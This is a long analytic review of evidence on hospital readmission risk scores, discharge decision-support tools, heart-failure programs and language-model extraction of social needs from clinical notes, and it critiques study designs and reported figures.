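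In an early study at one hospital, researchers scored 281 patients without showing case managers the results, then scored another 252 and shared the results with them. The 30-day readmission rate for high-risk patients fell by six percentage points, or about a quarter. *What is the evidence for the management of patients along the pathway*, a review of ways to avoid unplanned admissions, notes that other changes between the two phases could have caused the fall.

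The team then installed D2S2 as software in three hospitals. On the six units that used it, 30-day readmissions of high-risk patients fell from 22.2% to 9.4%. Among all patients on those units, they fell from 13.1% to 8.8%, a relative reduction of a third, and the reduction at 60 days was slightly larger. The study compared these units with 76 others over the same period. The health system was still using the software 22 months later.

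These results are far better than those of the Penn readmission flag, and advice that leads directly to a referral may well work better than a warning. But the drop in readmissions is suspiciously large. If low-risk patients did no better than before, the published rates fit a group in which about a third of patients were high-risk and the rest were readmitted about 8.5% of the time. The alert would then have lowered the high-risk patients' readmission rate almost to that of everyone else. To do that, post-acute care would have had to prevent more than half of their readmissions, even though some patients turn it down and others would have received it without the alert.

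The comparison units make it less likely that a fall across the whole health system explains the result. But the software was not assigned to units at random, and a unit with a keen manager might volunteer for a new tool and improve for other reasons. Regression to the mean could also contribute if the hospitals chose units whose recent results had been unusually poor.

The lead researcher, Bowles, also had a financial interest in the product. RightCare Solutions sold D2S2, and *Reducing Hospital Readmission Rates with Data Analytics*, a leaflet from the nursing-school association AACN, describes Bowles as a co-founder of the company, which turned the tool into software. According to the disclosure in a related paper, *Higher 30-Day and 60-Day Readmissions Among Patients Who Refuse Post Acute Care* (2015), Bowles acquired equity in RightCare after the team had finished that paper's study,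 and the university required an independent statistician to complete the analysis. Those safeguards are sensible, but a result this large from a tool's own developer needs an outside trial.

Outside researchers have tested how well a RightCare score predicts readmission. *Assessment of Machine Learning vs Standard Prediction Rules for Predicting Hospital Readmissions* (Morgan, Bame and colleagues, 2019) covered 2,291 patients at a suburban hospital in Maryland. The score flagged 41.5% of them, all of whom would have needed follow-up if the hospital had used it as a readmission flag. Those patients accounted for 57.7% of the readmissions. The score's C statistic was 0.64, barely better than that of Penn's count of past admissions. The company's formula is secret, so the score may differ from the D2S2 that Penn studied. D2S2 was designed to find patients who need post-acute care, and a patient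 can need a home nurse without being likely to return to the hospital.

### DIRECT and the same number of referrals

DIRECT advised first on whether to refer a patient to post-acute care and, if so, whether to choose home care or a facility. Bowles's team built it from the judgments of physicians, nurses, social workers and physical therapists, who reviewed nearly 1,500 real hospital cases and recorded what they would have done. Of the three Penn tools, it came closest to a social-risk flag. Bowles told Melinda Young in an interview that its inputs included the patient's caregiver, access to the house and the condition of the house.

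The software ran 24 hours after admission, and case managers received a spreadsheet twice a day with its recommendations for their patients. They could start preparing a family for a nursing facility early in the stay instead of just before discharge.

The study took place in two hospitals. For four months the software ran without showing staff its advice while they planned discharges as usual, and for the next six months case managers saw the advice, according to Medical Xpress (2018). The study compared 3,302 patients from the first period with 5,006 from the second. DIRECT recommended post-acute care for about a quarter more patients than staff referred, but the share of patients with a referral did not change significantly once staff could see the advice. Readmissions still fell at every interval the team measured, from the day of discharge to 30 days. Return visits to the emergency department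 stayed the same.

Readmissions could fall without extra referrals if staff referred different patients, and the characteristics of referred patients did change. As a hypothetical example, suppose a ward has 100 patients, 30 of whom need post-acute care, and staff always refer 30. Patients who need care return 25% of the time without it and 15% of the time with it, while everyone else returns 8% of the time either way. If staff refer 18 patients who need care and 12 who don't, about 11.3 patients return. If the advice helps staff refer 24 who need it and 6 who don't, about 10.7 return. The reduction is only 0.6 percentage points, even with a big improvement in staff's choices and a service that works well.

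DIRECT may also have changed the timing of referrals or the type of care, which a simple count would not show. For example, a home care agency that hears about a patient three days before discharge has time to arrange a visit for the patient's first morning at home.

The unchanged emergency visits are harder to explain. Visiting nurses may have sent patients to the emergency department early enough for doctors to treat them and send them home. But the same pattern would appear if the hospitals had started keeping more returning patients for observation instead of admitting them, because US hospitals bill observation as outpatient care. The readmission rate would then fall without any change in patients' health.

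A before-and-after study can't rule out that kind of explanation, or a push from managers to cut readmissions during the same months. The researchers adjusted for measured differences between the two groups of patients, but not for unrecorded ones. D2S2 had comparison units, while the DIRECT study compared two hospitals only with their own earlier results.

The largest improvements came when both DIRECT and the clinicians favored referral. They may partly reflect differences between patients, because those whose discharge matches a recommendation tend to differ from the rest. *Association of Decision Support for Hospital Discharge Disposition With Outcomes* (2019) evaluated a similar tool from the company Remedy Partners, which recommended home, home nursing or a facility for Medicare patients. When the discharge matched the advice, the odds of readmission within 90 days were 8% lower and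 spending was $860 lower, but those patients were also younger and had fewer major complications. The company's researchers also compared all 15,887 patients assessed with the tool, whether or not their discharge matched the advice, with about 132,000 others. They found no difference in readmissions and no clear difference in spending.

That broader comparison has its own weakness, because hospitals chose whether to use the tool and may have used it for sicker patients, a difference that statistical adjustment may not have removed. But it is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy such software, because the hospital's patients will include people who can't or won't follow the advice.

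### Patients who refuse post-acute care

Many patients refuse the care that these tools recommend. *Higher 30-Day and 60-Day Readmissions Among Patients Who Refuse Post Acute Care* followed 495 patients aged 55 and over who were offered post-acute care at two hospitals, in Philadelphia and New York, and 139 (28%) refused. If the same share refused in the 1,000 admissions above, about 130 flagged patients would get help instead of 180, and the overall readmission rate would fall by about 0.8 percentage points instead of 1.1.

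The people who refused were on average five years younger than those who accepted, less severely ill, and more likely to be married and to have private insurance. About a third told staff they saw no need for nursing, and 8% planned to rely on a caregiver. The record contains no reason for almost half. That is a missed opportunity, because a discharge planner can address a fear of strangers in the house or a misunderstanding about what a nurse would do only after learning of it.

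In Young's interview, Bowles explains that some patients refuse a service because they lack insurance for it or can't afford their share of the bill, and that DIRECT didn't factor in insurance. It also didn't factor in whether a patient was homebound, which Medicare generally requires before it pays for home nursing. The software could therefore recommend care that a patient had no realistic way of getting.

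Within 30 days, 21% of patients who refused post-acute care were readmitted, compared with 16% of those who accepted it. The group was small enough that chance could explain the gap. After statistical adjustment, the odds of readmission were about twice as high among those who refused, and the paper concludes that post-acute care has a "powerful effect" in preventing readmission.

The evidence is weaker than that, partly because the researchers' adjustments included quality of life and unmet needs, measured by phone one to two weeks after discharge. By then, a visiting nurse or an early return to the hospital could have changed both, and adjusting for something the care affects can distort the estimate of its benefit. People who refuse a nurse may also be less likely to take their medicines or keep appointments. The sample excluded patients who did not speak English or had cognitive impairment,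 so refusal could be more or less common on an ordinary ward.

### What later studies have found

Prediction has improved since Penn's first flag. *Incorporating clinical and demographic data into the Elixhauser Comorbidity Model* cites a review of readmission models that use electronic records, in which the C statistic averaged 0.71 for traditional models and 0.74 for machine learning. In Maryland, Morgan and colleagues' machine-learning score used 382 items from the record and had a C statistic of 0.72 two days after admission and 0.78 at discharge. The discharge score predicts better but leaves staff little time to arrange anything.

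A high C statistic can also mislead. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) used more than 40,000 hospital stays in Taiwan to build and test a new model. Their hospital's existing flag, a set of fixed rules, predicted returns poorly, with 24.5% of flagged patients returning compared with 19.6% of the others. The new model's C statistic was 0.82, but most of its predictive power came from a label for planned admissions and discharges. Of the patients with that label, 74% returned within 30 days, many of them probably for scheduled treatment that discharge planners would not want to prevent. When the team refitted the model without the stays that had this label, its C statistic fell to 0.73. Nobody has yet used the model to guide care, so its effect on patients is unknown.

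Trials of help for high-risk patients have had mixed results. CTU Bern's *TARGET-READ* (2023) summarizes a Swiss trial in which researchers used a readmission score to select 1,386 patients and randomly assigned half to a package of help that included a check of their medicines. Within 30 days, 21% of the patients who got the package had died or had an unplanned readmission, compared with 19% of the others. The score had identified high-risk patients, but the package made no detectable difference to their outcomes. mHealthIntelligence's *Text-based virtual care program did not improve post-discharge outcomes* describes a trial of automated follow-up that also found no benefit. Patients received texts asking whether they needed anything, and staff phoned those who needed more care. Among the 4,736 patients in the trial, 23.9% of the texting group and 23.4% of the rest returned to a hospital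 or emergency department within 30 days.

A broader analysis found more favorable results. In *Electronic Health Record Interventions to Reduce Risk of Hospital Readmissions*, Pattar, Ackroyd and colleagues (2025) pooled 41 randomized trials with data on 30-day readmission and found 17% lower odds among patients who got help that used the electronic record. But results varied widely, and a new trial's result would be expected to fall anywhere from a 66% reduction in the odds to a doubling. Most programs combined several services, and two-thirds of all the trials in the review included remote monitoring, in which staff track a patient's condition at home. The average is therefore weak evidence of what a hospital would gain from a flag alone.

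Recent evidence on discharge advice is more limited. ReachMD's *Thrive Trial Shows Increase in Home Health Referrals for Medicaid Patients* (2026) reports that trained discharge planners were more likely to refer eligible patients to home care than planners who had not yet started training. DIRECT's advice, by contrast, had not changed the number of referrals. More referrals don't establish that patients were better off, and the Penn studies suggest that many patients will refuse home care.

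Some researchers now think flags should identify the patients most likely to benefit from help, who may not be those at highest risk. Suppose a program would lower one patient's chance of readmission from 40% to 39% and another's from 15% to 10%. A risk flag would select the first patient, although the second would benefit five times as much. A team can estimate these benefits by fitting one model to patients who had the program and another to patients who did not, using both to predict each new patient's chance of readmission, and taking the difference.

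Kaiser Permanente, a large health system and insurer, tried this in northern California. It already offered high-risk patients a month of phone calls, medicine checks and help with appointments. *Predictive model paired with case management reduced rate of readmitted hospital patients*, from the Kaiser Permanente Division of Research, linked that program to a 10% lower risk of readmission. In *Expanding care coordination in an integrated health system through causal machine learning*, Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) then chose lower-risk patients by how much they were predicted to benefit, and randomly assigned 9,959 of them to the program or to usual care. Within 30 days, 7.7% of the program group and 8.2% of the usual-care group had returned, a difference that could be due to chance. Case managers could overrule the assignment, for example when a patient already had home nursing,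 which made any effect harder to detect. Because every patient in the trial had a high predicted benefit, the trial couldn't test whether choosing patients this way works better than choosing them by risk.

The Kaiser trial also shows how far a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Before the trial, readmissions among eligible patients were 97% of the number expected from their health. During it they were 79%, a relative fall of almost a fifth, and the improvement lasted. Marafino and colleagues present this as encouraging, but most of the fall probably had other causes, because the randomized groups differed by only about 6% and only half the patients were assigned to the program. If Kaiser had introduced the program for everyone, as Penn did with DIRECT, the whole improvement might have seemed to come from the program.

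*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* compared choosing patients by predicted benefit with choosing them by risk, among people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Patients whom staff contacted because of predicted benefit made fewer emergency and hospital visits than those contacted because of high risk. The study was not randomized, and it concerned care in the community, not discharge. The benefit score seemed to find more people with new diagnoses, insurance denials and social needs, while the risk score found people with several chronic illnesses, frequent hospital stays and fewer social needs. A hospital that uses a general readmission score to find patients with social needs may therefore be selecting the wrong patients.

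## Heart failure decision support and AI reading of notes at San Francisco General

Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital, a county safety-net hospital, combined a readmission score with treatment advice and a team that could act on it. The program covers only patients with heart failure, in which the heart pumps too poorly to meet the body's needs and fluid often builds up in the lungs and legs. These patients accounted for more than 40% of the hospital's unplanned readmissions, according to the team's own evaluation, *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* (2025). The hospital stood to lose $1.2 million a year in performance-based funding if its readmission rate stayed high.

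Social problems predicted these readmissions better than other illnesses did. In *Predictors of All-Cause 30-Day Readmissions in Patients with Heart Failure* (2023), Steverson, Marano and colleagues reviewed the records of 290 of the hospital's patients. Of the 48 who were homeless, 20 returned within 30 days, compared with 43 of the 209 who had a home. Diabetes, kidney disease and lung disease made no detectable difference. Prescribing habits may have added to the problem. The team at Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital reports in its *2024 Application Summary for Bernard J. Tyson National Award* (2024) that several clinicians were reluctant to prescribe standard heart medicines to patients they thought unlikely to come to follow-up visits, for example because they were homeless or used drugs.

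### From a paper checklist to a dashboard

The program began with a paper checklist, which one inpatient service tried for six months. Before a patient with heart failure left, staff had to clear the excess fluid, choose medicines with the patient's social circumstances in mind, and arrange visits to primary care and cardiology within seven days. Because the paper form was separate from the electronic record, the team rebuilt it as an interactive tool inside Epic. The tool combines data from the record with the doctor's answers, recommends treatment, and shows which tasks remain. Lucas Zier, the cardiologist who leads the work, told Healthcare Innovation (*Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net*, 2025) that a positive methamphetamine screen, for example, triggers a referral to the addiction care team.

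The tool also displays a readmission risk from a predictive model that Epic supplied. The model is a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and used 70 items from the record. If the risk is high, the tool prompts the doctor to make a priority referral to the heart failure clinic. Every heart failure inpatient is referred to that clinic, so a high score only moves a patient up the queue. A false alarm doesn't create an extra appointment, but it may make another patient wait longer.

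After discharge, the same scores appear on a dashboard that covers all the health system's heart failure patients. The Heart Team, which includes specialists in heart failure, primary care, addiction, palliative care and social medicine, meets monthly to plan medical and social care for the patients at highest risk. It then carries out each plan with the patient's usual clinicians. Before the dashboard, the team relied on colleagues to mention patients who might need its help.

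### How well the model picked patients

The model's area under the curve (C statistic) was 0.72, compared with 0.61 for the Penn flag. The model caught 79.7% of readmissions, and 21.3% of the patients it flagged were readmitted. The second figure is odd because 24% to 28% of the hospital's heart failure inpatients were being readmitted. If the figure came from those inpatients, a patient chosen at random would have been more likely to return than one the model flagged. The team may have measured accuracy in a broader group with a lower readmission rate, such as all inpatients.

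The first model contained no social data. In August 2024 the hospital replaced it with its own 49-item model, which includes some social items. The team reports a better positive predictive value but an equivalent area under the curve, so the new model ranks patients no better overall. *Implementing a Predictive Model to Reduce Hospital Readmissions* (Gasga, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of the hospital's model with a positive predictive value of 19% and a sensitivity of 62%, both lower than the published figures for Epic's model. This version's most useful inputs were the number of emergency visits in the past year and two blood tests. Staff had to connect each item to Epic by hand, which limited them to 50 of the more than 3,000 available.

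### Readmissions, deaths and money

The evaluation is an interrupted time series from October 2015 to January 2023. Readmissions within 30 days averaged 27.9% before the program and 23.9% after it. The researchers also compared the hospital with five other safety-net hospitals in California. At the start, the odds of readmission in San Francisco were 58% higher than at those hospitals and appeared to be rising. After the program began, the odds fell faster in San Francisco than at the other hospitals, and the ratio of its odds to theirs shrank by about 9% a year (plausible range 2% to 16%). At that rate, San Francisco's odds after four and a half years would be about a third lower than if it had only kept pace with the others.

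The readmission gap between Black patients and others also closed. In 2018, 33.5% of Black patients with heart failure returned within 30 days, compared with 28.1% of all heart failure patients. This comparison understates the gap because the second figure includes Black patients. If they made up about four in ten of the total, as in the Steverson study, the rate for everyone else was about 24%, nine points lower. By 2022 there was no significant difference. Consistent treatment is a plausible reason, since a checklist that recommends the same drugs for everyone leaves less room for doctors to guess who will take them.

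The death rate after a first heart failure admission was also 18% lower in the program period than in the three years before it (hazard ratio 0.82), with a plausible range of 1% to 32% lower. In the interview, Zier said that mortality had also fallen compared with the peer hospitals, but the published evaluation had death records only for San Francisco. Its estimate therefore includes any general improvement in heart failure treatment over those years.

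The hospital met its readmission targets every year from 2018 to 2023 and kept $7.2 million. The tool cost $1 million to develop, not counting running costs such as the Heart Team's time.

### Why the award material gives a larger fall

The fall from 33% to 20% described in the hospital's award application is more than three times the fall in the evaluation because the two use different dates.

| Source | Starting rate | Later rate | Fall |
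|---|---|---|---|
| *Reducing Readmissions in the Safety Net Through AI and Automation* | 27.9%, average before the program | 23.9%, average after it began | 4 points |
| Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital | 33%, the peak in 2018 | 20%, at the end of 2023 | 13 points |
| Healthcare Innovation | about 34%, the peak | about 19%, the lowest point | 15 points |

Comparing the worst point with one of the best exaggerates almost any change. Zier's remarks suggest that the extremes are monthly rates. The hospital treated roughly 40 heart failure patients a month in the Steverson study, and with so few patients, monthly figures would typically differ from a true rate of 28% by about seven points by chance. Chance could therefore easily produce a month at 33%, or a month at 20% once the true rate had fallen to 24%. The later end date may account for some of the difference, because readmissions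 could have kept falling during 2023. But the 4-point fall is the better estimate of the change over the period the researchers analyzed.

San Francisco General Hospital Foundation's *Predictive Analytics Using Artificial Intelligence for Health Equity* (2023), a fundraising brochure, advertises a "13% reduction" without explaining that the figure is in percentage points and measured from a peak. It also says social data made the hospital's predictions "vastly more accurate", but the model in clinical use at the time used no social data.

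### Which part worked

The evaluation can't separate the model's effect from that of the checklist, the Heart Team or the effort to spread good treatment. The evaluation team acknowledges this. It thinks hospitals without predictive AI could still improve outcomes with automated checklists, and recommends these as the first step.

The pilot supports that advice. Among 103 patients whose doctors used the paper checklist, 17.5% returned within 30 days, compared with 29.9% of 187 patients discharged without it. The checklist patients were also more likely to go home on the recommended drugs. For example, 93% of those with a weak heartbeat got a beta blocker, compared with 73% in the other group. Patients were not randomly assigned to the checklist, and the 12-point difference probably overstates its effect. Still, the difference appeared without any predictive model. The fast appointments may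 have mattered less than the drugs. In the Steverson study, which covered the same months, 45% of readmitted patients had cardiology follow-up within seven days, as did 44% of those who were not readmitted. Doctors may have arranged the earliest visits for the sickest patients, which would hide a benefit.

The dates also make it hard to credit the software. According to the award application, the program started in June 2018, but the pilot of the paper checklist began that October, and the hospital did not move to Epic until 2019. The "after" period therefore includes months without the electronic tool, which could make its effect look larger or smaller than it was. The software also can't have produced the $1.2 million that the hospital kept for 2018, because it had not been installed yet.

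Regression to the mean is another possible cause. San Francisco had the highest readmission rate among its peers when the program began, and unusually high rates tend to move back toward the average. Comparison with the other hospitals helps rule out statewide changes, such as the pandemic, but not regression to the mean, because none of them started with a rate as high. Gasga and colleagues describe a randomized trial that was under way in outpatient clinics in 2024. Groups of clinics start using the tool at different times, in random order, and the researchers measure prescriptions, readmissions and deaths. The trial should give much better evidence about the effects of the outpatient version.

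Even if the program caused the whole improvement, that would be little evidence about food or housing flags. Most of the social help concerned drug use, especially methamphetamine, and included a joint clinic run by heart and addiction specialists. This focus was reasonable, since 27 of the 78 methamphetamine users in the Steverson study were readmitted. But homeless patients had an even higher readmission rate, and an addiction referral doesn't provide housing.

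### Alerts that almost nobody answers

Staff used the heart failure tool for 56% to 75% of inpatients with the condition, but across the health system, staff responded to some of Epic's Best Practice Advisories less than 1% of the time. At that rate, if a hospital displayed 1,000 accurate flags about social needs, staff would respond to fewer than ten, and a response might be only a click to close the window.

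The evaluation doesn't identify the ignored alerts or explain why staff ignored them. Staff may have been right to close some because they were irrelevant to the patient. Doctors also see many alerts in a day, and each interrupts another task. The heart failure tool instead gathers the discharge tasks in one place and helps the doctor complete them. The team ran workshops where clinicians suggested design changes, and it still holds monthly orientations for staff. A hospital could not easily repeat that much work for every flag.

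The team cites a randomized trial of alerts about heart failure patients' risk of death as evidence that a prediction without advice doesn't improve outcomes. Getting clinicians to use social information may be no easier. A SIREN researcher commenting on *The Whole Person Care Navigator* (2025), a proposal from the University of California, San Francisco to bring a social-needs tool to its own hospitals, recalled that very few clinicians had used the social-risk tools in an earlier study.

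### A search for 22 kinds of need

San Francisco General now also uses generative AI to search patients' records for social needs. *Deploying an AI-Based Social Needs Extraction Engine* (Raths, 2026) describes a system that reviews notes and coded data for 22 kinds of social and behavioral need and suggests services that might help. Social workers check the needs and the suggested services before any recommendation reaches a patient. The software can help fill in about 20 referral forms, and the team is building more.

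Social workers already do this search by hand before they meet a patient. Kothari, Vossler and colleagues (2025), in *When the Domain Expert Has No Time*, report that the hospital's 23 inpatient social workers spend more than 300 hours a week reading records, about 13 hours each. According to the UCSF proposal, the reading takes an estimated hour per patient, and social workers can't take part in the care of a quarter of patients on inpatient teams. If software did the reading well, they would have more time for patients, but nobody has yet published a measurement of the time saved.

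Accuracy figures exist for a 2025 prototype that extracted 15 kinds of information, but apparently not yet for the version that covers 22 needs. Outcome figures probably don't exist either, because in December 2026 the team was still developing the follow-up that would show whether referrals led to help.

Duke University's health system uses AI at a later stage. DIHI, its innovation institute, describes software that writes a summary of social needs for every hospitalized patient, which staff can read the day after discharge. Clinical teams have used these summaries since November 2025 to plan how to help patients. Staff can use them for a follow-up call, but they come too late to change the discharge plan.

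### How a language model finds a need in a note

Developers train a large language model on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, then train it further to follow written instructions. To extract social needs, they give it a clinical note with definitions of each need and ask for an answer in a fixed format. If a nurse has written that a patient has been "on his cousin's couch since the landlord changed the locks", a search for "homeless" or "eviction" would miss it, but a language model can recognize unstable housing from the meaning of the sentence. The model must also ignore text that doesn't describe a current need, such as a mention of a shelter stay ten years ago or a doctor's advice about what to do if the rent goes up.

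Writing the prompts required local knowledge. The data scientists had little experience of social work, and the social workers could spare only an hour every few weeks. Kothari and colleagues therefore took terms from the hospital's training materials and examples from old social work notes, and asked clinicians with some knowledge of data science to find ambiguities. The first prompt for mental health covered any mention of it. The final one listed symptoms and local treatment programs, and included examples that should not count, such as a resident who felt scared.

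The team used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. On 85 notes, the prototype agreed with human readers 89% of the time, as often as the readers agreed with one another. Agreement was 95% for food, 86% for safety and 85% for housing, but only 65% for the reason staff had asked for a social worker. The readers were clinicians, researchers and data scientists, because the social workers had no time to take part.

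Agreement can look high when a need is rare. If only five of the 85 notes mentioned a food problem, software that answered "no" every time would agree with the readers on 94% of the notes. The 95% figure for food therefore doesn't show how many patients with food problems the prototype would miss.

Readers without a social worker's training found partner violence too difficult to judge, so the team replaced it with a broader category they could check, "safety concerns". This made the results more reliable but less specific, since the category covers both a mild worry and a violent partner. The display partly makes up for this by quoting the notes so that a social worker can check the evidence. It also marks the items that need closer checking.

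### Accuracy in notes and in patients' lives

Newer models do well when researchers give them short passages. Wang, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Social Determinants of Health From Electronic Health Records*, tested seven OpenAI models on 226 passages from the records of Mass General Brigham, a large Boston health system. They scored each method with F1, which combines precision (another name for positive predictive value) and recall (another name for sensitivity):

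F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score is close to 1 only when precision and recall are both high. Hand-written rules were usually right (precision 0.96) but missed about a third of the social information (recall 0.68). GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.89, and a combination of the rules and GPT models reached 0.92, with a precision of 0.93 and a recall of 0.90.

The test was easier than reading notes on a hospital ward. The researchers found the passages using keywords and rules, so the test left out social problems described in unexpected words. Each passage was also short, with 150 characters of context on either side of the relevant words. Khan, Landes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Social Determinants of Health Prediction for ICD-9 Code with Reasoning Models* that whole admissions are harder because the relevant facts may be far apart. For example, a social worker's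 note on Monday may report that a patient has lost her apartment, and another on Thursday that her sister has taken her in.

*Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tougher test at the University of Florida, which checked whether software that reads notes finds the needs that patients themselves report. The researchers ran a program called SODA on a year of notes for 414 patients, who had also completed a confidential survey. SODA uses an older kind of language model that its developers trained specifically for this task, and it had scored above 0.90 on notes that experts had labeled.

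| Problem | Patients who reported it | Patients SODA flagged | Patients in both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable housing | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Lack of transportation | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Trouble affording basics | 177 | 58 | 29 |
| Partner violence | 18 | 49 | 1 |
| Drug use | 15 | 44 | 0 |

These results are poor, but they don't measure the software alone. Clinicians may not have learned of a need, or may not have recorded it. The program may also have missed what they wrote, or used a different definition from the survey's. The researchers could not determine how much each cause contributed. SODA found no housing or transportation problems in a year of notes for 414 people, which is suspicious and could be due to a fault in how the program sorted its findings. A newer model might do better with the same notes.

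Patients' answers were inconsistent too. Of the 22 people who reported unstable housing in the confidential survey, only three had reported it on the health system's routine questionnaire. Some people's housing may have changed between the two, and others may not have wanted their clinic to know. A hospital that used only the questionnaire or only software would miss some needs that the other method would identify.

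When AI is reported to find needs in nearly every patient, the count may include facts that are not needs. *Improving social determinants of health documentation in French electronic health records* reports that a language model found at least one social factor in 95.8% of patients at a hospital in Nantes, while diagnostic codes identified 2.8%. But the factors included marital status, children and occupation, which most patients have in their notes. The model did well on those and worse on housing and income, which matter more for a discharge.

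### Differences between patient groups

A language model can also give different answers about patients in the same circumstances. Healthcare Dive's *Generative AI can identify social determinants of health data in notes* describes a 2024 study in which researchers added a patient's race or gender to the text. GPT-4 changed its answer more often than smaller models the researchers had trained for the task. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so estimating the bias of current models would require repeating the test on them.

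Few of the newer studies answer the question. Wang, Guo and colleagues wanted half of their survey sample to be Black, but only 23% of the patients with all the necessary data were Black, which makes differences by race harder to detect. Kothari and colleagues break down their main results by type of need, not by patient group. The UCSF proposal includes tests in protected groups and a randomized trial among social workers and doctors.

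Gasga and colleagues did publish results by race for the hospital's own readmission model. The area under the curve was 0.78 for Black and Asian patients, 0.69 for white patients and 0.67 for everyone else. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the model may work equally well for all groups. The area under the curve measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk, not whether its risk estimates are too high or too low for one group.

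The notes themselves can be biased. If clinicians ask some patients about housing more often than others, or write down more of what those patients tell them, even a model that reads every note perfectly will still find more needs among those patients. Comparing the model with human readers of the same notes can't detect this bias, because the readers don't see what clinicians didn't ask or record.

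## Trials that put social-risk information in front of care teams

To find out whether staff plan a discharge differently once they know that a patient has no food or no ride home, researchers have to give that information to some care teams and withhold it from others, because tests of accuracy can't show it. The closest attempt with adult inpatients, in Utah, compared earlier patients with later ones instead of assigning them at random.

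### The Utah inpatient trial

Wallace, Bristol and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Social Risk Screening on Discharge Care Processes and Postdischarge Outcomes*, studied three medical and two surgical services at a 528-bed university hospital. Nurse case managers asked patients 14 questions at intake. Ten covered needs such as food, housing and transportation, and four asked whether anyone could help with tasks such as errands, meals and medicines. The case manager then judged whether the patient would have adequate resources of their own after discharge. If the answer was "no" or "not likely", a banner appeared on the discharge planning page of the patient's record. At 10 a.m. every weekday, research staff checked for new answers like these and messaged the patient's attending physician.

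The flag was therefore only partly automated, and a hospital that adopted the banner without the research staff would have only part of the alert. The trial also delivered a weaker intervention than planned. According to its registry record, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Social Needs and Resources in the Evaluation and Enhancement of Discharge Support*, the team meant to present the answers at routine discharge rounds, but COVID-19 restrictions on contact forced it to rely on the electronic record.

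The study covered 4,130 patients who completed a telephone survey before leaving the hospital, 2,383 in the year before the change and 1,747 in the 17 months after it. Case managers screened 457 (26%) of the later group. According to the registry record, the study was meant to track changes in discharge plans, but nobody tracked what the teams did about the risks they learned of.

Readmissions within 30 days fell from 27% to 17%, but the two groups of patients were very different. Surgical patients made up 45% of the first group and 76% of the second, and planned admissions rose from 27% to 38%. After adjusting for these differences and for the existing trend, Wallace and colleagues found that the odds of readmission were 9% lower after the change, with a plausible range from 44% lower to 46% higher. For a group that starts at 27%, that range corresponds to readmission rates of about 17%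 to 35%. The study found no effect, but it couldn't rule out a large one in either direction.

Patients also did not feel readier to leave, but the median readiness score was already 8.75 out of 10, which left little room for improvement. They did not report coping better at home either, although only 753 of them answered that survey two weeks later.

Two measures of the discharge process did change. The adjusted odds of leaving after 2 p.m. fell by 32% at launch, though the unadjusted share barely moved (59% before, 58% after). The odds that staff documented contact with the family had been rising by 18% a month before the change and fell by about 4% a month afterwards (1.18 × 0.81 = 0.96). The abstract reports the change between these two trends as a "19% decrease per month". Staff still documented family contact for a larger share of patients after the change (72%) than before it (67%).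 Wallace and colleagues suspect that the pandemic affected both measures, which seems more likely than that the fourteen questions discouraged families.

Interviews with 15 attending physicians help explain why so little happened. They felt responsible for sending patients somewhere safe, but they learned about home circumstances from case managers' notes and conversations before rounds, and showed little interest in a structured form. One doubted the need to question a patient with a well-dressed relative and double private insurance. This is a good argument for asking everyone, because physicians who judge need by appearance will miss people. Another felt "vastly limited" in helping patients without housing or food. Only 15 of the 51 physicians invited took part, and the rest may have cared even less about the banner.

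The Utah questions may also have been more useful for learning who had help at home than for counting needs. Wallace, Park and Guo found in *Reconsidering risk* that patients with more practical support had 24% lower odds of an emergency visit within 30 days, though the result was of borderline statistical significance. Unmet social needs did not clearly predict either emergency visits or readmissions. A flag for having nobody at home to help might identify more of the patients who will struggle than a flag for food or transportation needs, but no trial has compared them.

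### No randomized result from hospital wards

As of December 2026, no randomized trial of a social-risk flag for adult inpatients appears to have reported results. The Accountable Health Communities trial randomized patients to navigation rather than to a flag, and alerts about violence or suicide involve different questions.

In *Approaches to identifying social needs*, Cullen, Brown and colleagues studied adults who had brought children to an emergency department or one of two clinics. They randomly assigned each adult to a social-risk questionnaire, a menu of available help, or no assessment. Clinical Futures, a research center at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, reports that the menu was better than the questionnaire at identifying families who wanted help. A hospital could base its flag on families' answers to a menu, and staff would then spend less time on people who intend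 to decline. The trial didn't test what staff do with answers to either the questionnaire or the menu.

The closest test of a predictive social-risk score in a hospital is at an emergency department in Indianapolis. Mazurenko, Harle and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of a clinical decision support system with prediction modeling*, describe software that estimates each patient's chance of having any of five problems: unstable housing, lack of food, lack of transportation, money trouble and a history of legal involvement. For each problem, it labels the patient high, medium or low risk, with about a third of patients in each band. With bands this large, many patients labeled high risk for an uncommon problem will not have it. If 10% of patients lacked transportation, for example, at least 70% of those labeled high risk would have transportation, however good the model.

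Clinicians see the scores only if they choose to open them. The researchers will compare screening, referrals and return visits with those at other emergency departments in the city, before and after launch, without random assignment. They expect to be able to detect a fall in 30-day return visits from 10.5% to about 8.6%, which would be a large effect for a score that some clinicians may never look at. The study excludes admitted patients, so it will provide little evidence about discharge from a ward. Syfrah (2024), a website that copies registry records, lists the study as due to finish in December 2025, and no results seem to have been published.

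Mazurenko and colleagues mention their group's earlier trial in primary care, in which prediction scores increased referrals to social services. *Impact of Social Risk Decision Support*, on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes another Indiana University study, planned for nine safety-net clinics. The researchers withdrew it before enrolling any participants, and it would not have been randomized either.

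### Alerts in six community clinics

Randomized evidence does exist for clinics. OCHIN, a nonprofit network, provides a shared version of Epic to community clinics, many of whose patients are poor. McGrath, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Social risk-informed decision support and blood pressure control*, compared six of its clinics that received a set of social-risk tools with 44 that did not, over 12 months. (OCHIN (2026) gives 20 control sites in its own summary, but the registry lists 50 clinics in all, which fits the paper's figure.)

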